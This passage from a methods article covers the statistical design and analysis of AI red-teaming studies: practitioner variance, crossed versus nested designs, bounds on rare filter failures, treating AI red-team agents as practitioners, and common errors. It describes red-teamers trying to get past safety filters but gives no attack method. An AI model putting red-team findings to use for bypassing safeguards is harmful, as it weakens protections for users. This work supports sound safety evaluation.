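With few practitioners, these estimates are very uncertain. If the ten-person study estimated the interaction variance at 5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1 to 27. At the upper end, the crossed study's standard error would be 2.5 instead of 1.36. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* recommends at least 30 therapists for a precise estimate of therapist effects, but even 30 red-teamers would leave an interval from 1.6 to 12.5. A company that takes its planning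 figures from a small pilot should therefore check whether its design would still work if the interaction variance were several times larger.

Small studies often estimate a variance as exactly zero. In their simulated trials, Walwyn and colleagues found that at least one of the two variance estimates was zero in 14% of runs, although neither true variance was zero. The figure rose to 40% when patients' outlook for recovery also varied and the trial assigned them to therapists at random. If the software estimates the interaction variance as zero, the analysis assumes there is no interaction, and the test of the techniques understates the uncertainty.

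Like Crits-Christoph and Mintz, *Cost-efficient designs* advises against dropping practitioners from the model even when the differences between them are not significant. One way to handle unstable estimates is a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about how large the variances are likely to be. This prevents absurd estimates but cannot make up for recruiting too few people. Hardy and colleagues used such a method to estimate how closely scaffolds agreed on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Online-Mind2Web, where they had only two scaffolds, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

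### Testing and reporting the difference

In a balanced study, the analyst can avoid most of this difficulty. For a crossed design, she subtracts each red-teamer's average with X from the same person's average with Y, then runs an ordinary *t* test on the ten differences. For a nested design, she averages each red-teamer's results and compares the ten averages for X with the ten for Y. Kahan and Morris used the second method because more elaborate models may perform badly with few therapists.

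Suppose that harm is 4 points lower with X than with Y:

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed, one difference per person | 1.36 | 0.9 to 7.1 |
| Nested, one average per person | 1.96 | −0.1 to 8.1 |
| Nested, ignoring practitioners | 1.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 |

Ignoring practitioners turns an inconclusive result into an apparently clear win for X.

The first two intervals are also wider because they correct for the small number of people. The analyst multiplies the standard error by 2.26 in the crossed study, which has nine degrees of freedom, and by 2.10 in the nested one, which has 18. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends this kind of correction when there are fewer than about 40 independent observations. Using the usual 1.96 in the crossed study would raise the false-positive rate from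 5% to about 8%.

When people make unequal numbers of attempts, the analyst needs the full model and an approximation for the degrees of freedom. Satterthwaite's method is a common choice, and *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment* found it accurate in simulations where one treatment was delivered in groups. However, *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* found that in studies with only four groups, neither Satterthwaite's method nor its main alternative, Kenward and Roger's, fully corrected intervals that were too narrow.

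A report should also give an interval for the practitioner variance. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* gave a standard error for its therapist variance, which implies that the therapists' share of 5.8% could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. It also plotted each therapist's estimated effect with an interval, and 43 of the 61 therapists could not be distinguished from the average. If a company ranked its red-teamers using similar data, the ranking would mostly reflect noise.

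### Adding allegiance, raters and instructions

The same model can include other human influences if they vary independently of the technique. The analyst can code allegiance for each score as +1 if the tester's team built the technique under test, −1 if the team built the rival, and 0 if the team is neutral. In the earlier balanced design, which had an 8-point bias, the coefficient for allegiance would be 4, because each team's preference adds 4 points to its own technique's score and subtracts 4 from the rival's.

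With only two teams, the allegiance coefficient depends on a single comparison between them, however many people each team employs, and it includes any difference in their expertise. If X's inventors run the whole study, the allegiance column is identical to the technique column, so the analysis can't separate the two effects.

Including a term for the rater in the statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others. If raters might also favour a technique, the model needs an interaction between rater and technique. When several raters score the same answer, it also needs a term for the answer, because those scores are not independent. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) included random terms for expert rater and transcript in its analysis of simulated counselling by AI models. It also compared four AI raters, but one of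 them, Fable 5, ran through a different system from the others, so the study could not attribute differences between Fable 5's ratings and the others' to the AI model alone.

Instructions can be fixed terms if the study uses two or three particular wordings, or random terms if it samples many. An interaction term shows whether a change affects some targets more than others. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) included one between the model under test and temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Higher temperatures significantly reduced one model's success rate and had no effect on the other's. Adding terms does not always improve the fit. When the same study added another level that grouped its sets of tasks by subject, the statistical model fitted slightly worse.

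Some terms cannot be estimated together:

| Arrangement of the study | Effects that cannot be separated |
|---|---|
| Each red-teamer uses only one technique | Practitioner and interaction |
| Each red-teamer makes one attempt with each technique | Interaction and residual |
| One technique's inventors do all the testing | Technique and allegiance |
| Each technique has its own rater | Technique and the rater's strictness |
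| Red-teamers rate their own attempts | Skill at attacking and generosity in scoring |
| Each technique comes with its own instructions | Technique and instructions |

### When failures are rare

Most red-teamers may never succeed against a strong defence. Suppose that ten people each make 20 attempts to get past a filter and all 200 fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be about 3 divided by the number of attempts, or 1.5%.

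Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many independent attempts it takes to reduce the chance of seeing no failures of a defence to 5%. It takes 299 attempts if the true failure rate is 1%, about 3,000 if it is 0.1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 questions. Such tests can therefore give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

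Attempts by the same person are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of related attempts its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. Suppose the average red-teamer succeeds on 2% of attempts. If all red-teamers are equally skilled, the chance that ten people find nothing in 20 attempts each is 1.8%. If their skill varies enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same person, the chance rises to about 11%.

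A company worried about skilled attackers may care more about the share of people who can break the filter at all. For that question it has ten observations, not 200. Even if all ten people fail, up to 26% of similar people might succeed within 20 attempts. To lower that limit to 5%, the company would have to test 59 people and see all of them fail.

The same reasoning applies if one of the ten people succeeds six times and the others never do. The overall success rate is 3%, and an analysis that ignores practitioners gives an interval of 1.1% to 6.4%. But only one person in ten broke the filter, and the interval for that share is 0.3% to 45%.

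Comparing two techniques is also difficult when successes are rare. If nobody defeats X, the difference in log-odds has no finite estimate. In a crossed study, the analyst can instead count the people who defeated only one of the filters. If six people defeated only Y and nobody defeated only X, the probability of a split this uneven, in either direction, is about 3% for equally good filters. With five people it is about 6%.

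Kaur also points out that when a red-teamer adapts each prompt to the previous answer, the whole campaign is one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how often the same attackers would succeed against safe and unsafe models. If they would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, failure is nine times as likely when the model is safe. If they would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 85% against a safe one, failure is only 1.5 times as likely when the model is safe, and five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one in the first case. The evaluator should therefore have the same red-teamers attack a model with a known weakness, because their failure against the new filter means little if they cannot find that weakness.

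### When the practitioner is an AI agent

A hundred runs of one AI red-teaming agent still count as one practitioner. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same point about psychology studies that use language models as participants. Repeated answers may be independent draws from one model's range of behaviour, but they all come from the same trained network. Treating them as different participants makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow.

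Suppose that one agent attacks each filter 100 times, with the variances from the filter example. Software that counts only the residual gives a variance of 2 × 85 / 100 = 1.7 and a standard error of 1.3. That is correct if the company wants to know how this agent does against X and Y. If it wants to know how such agents do in general, the variance is 2 × (5 / 1 + 85 / 100) = 11.7 and the standard error is 3.4. Using ten agents, each with ten runs on every filter, would reduce the standard error to 1.6 with the same total number of runs. The study with one agent cannot reveal the problem, because estimating the interaction takes at least two agents.

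Kaur counts a repeated campaign as a new trial if it has a different operator or a different seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. A new seed is enough for estimating one agent's success rate, but it does not create a new practitioner. It is harder to decide whether the same model with a different scaffold or different instructions counts as a new practitioner, because two such agents may attack differently but share the model's blind spots. An analyst with several models and several agents built on each should include one term for the model and another for the agent within it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing a study's size on the number of independent units, not the number of responses.

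Running the target model repeatedly can cause similar confusion. Kaur describes the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience than the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

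### Common errors and their signs

A reader can often spot a faulty analysis from the software's output. The figures here are for the filter study with its 400 attempts.

| Error | Sign in the output |
|---|---|
| Ignoring practitioners | 398 degrees of freedom for the technique, instead of 9 (crossed) or 18 (nested) |
| Leaving the interaction out of a crossed study | 389 degrees of freedom instead of 9 |
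| Accepting a variance of zero | A "singular fit" or boundary warning, and a sudden rise in the degrees of freedom |
| Including two terms that always coincide | A missing coefficient, or a message that the model is "rank deficient" |
| Using log-odds when one technique has no successes | An enormous coefficient with an even larger standard error |
| Forgetting that both techniques faced the same requests | A standard error about as large as if the requests had been different |

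Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes making two of these mistakes. In a comparison of six models on the same 1,497 questions, the first analysis included a random term for each question's subject but not for the question itself. The standard error was 0.0157, close to what it would have been had each model answered different questions. Adding the missing term reduced it to 0.0130. In an early simulation, the software estimated both variances as zero and so did not detect the grouping that Mandujano Reyes had built into the data.

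Mandujano Reyes also shows that testing every pair of models without a correction makes false positives more likely. In simulations with four equally good models, which form six pairs, at least one pair differed significantly 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%. In the comparison of six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

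A judge's bias shifts the estimated difference without widening its interval, so the results show no sign of it, and more attempts only make the wrong answer look more precise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes analysing raw scores from AI judges as common but far too risky. The budget therefore has to cover both red-teamers and people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
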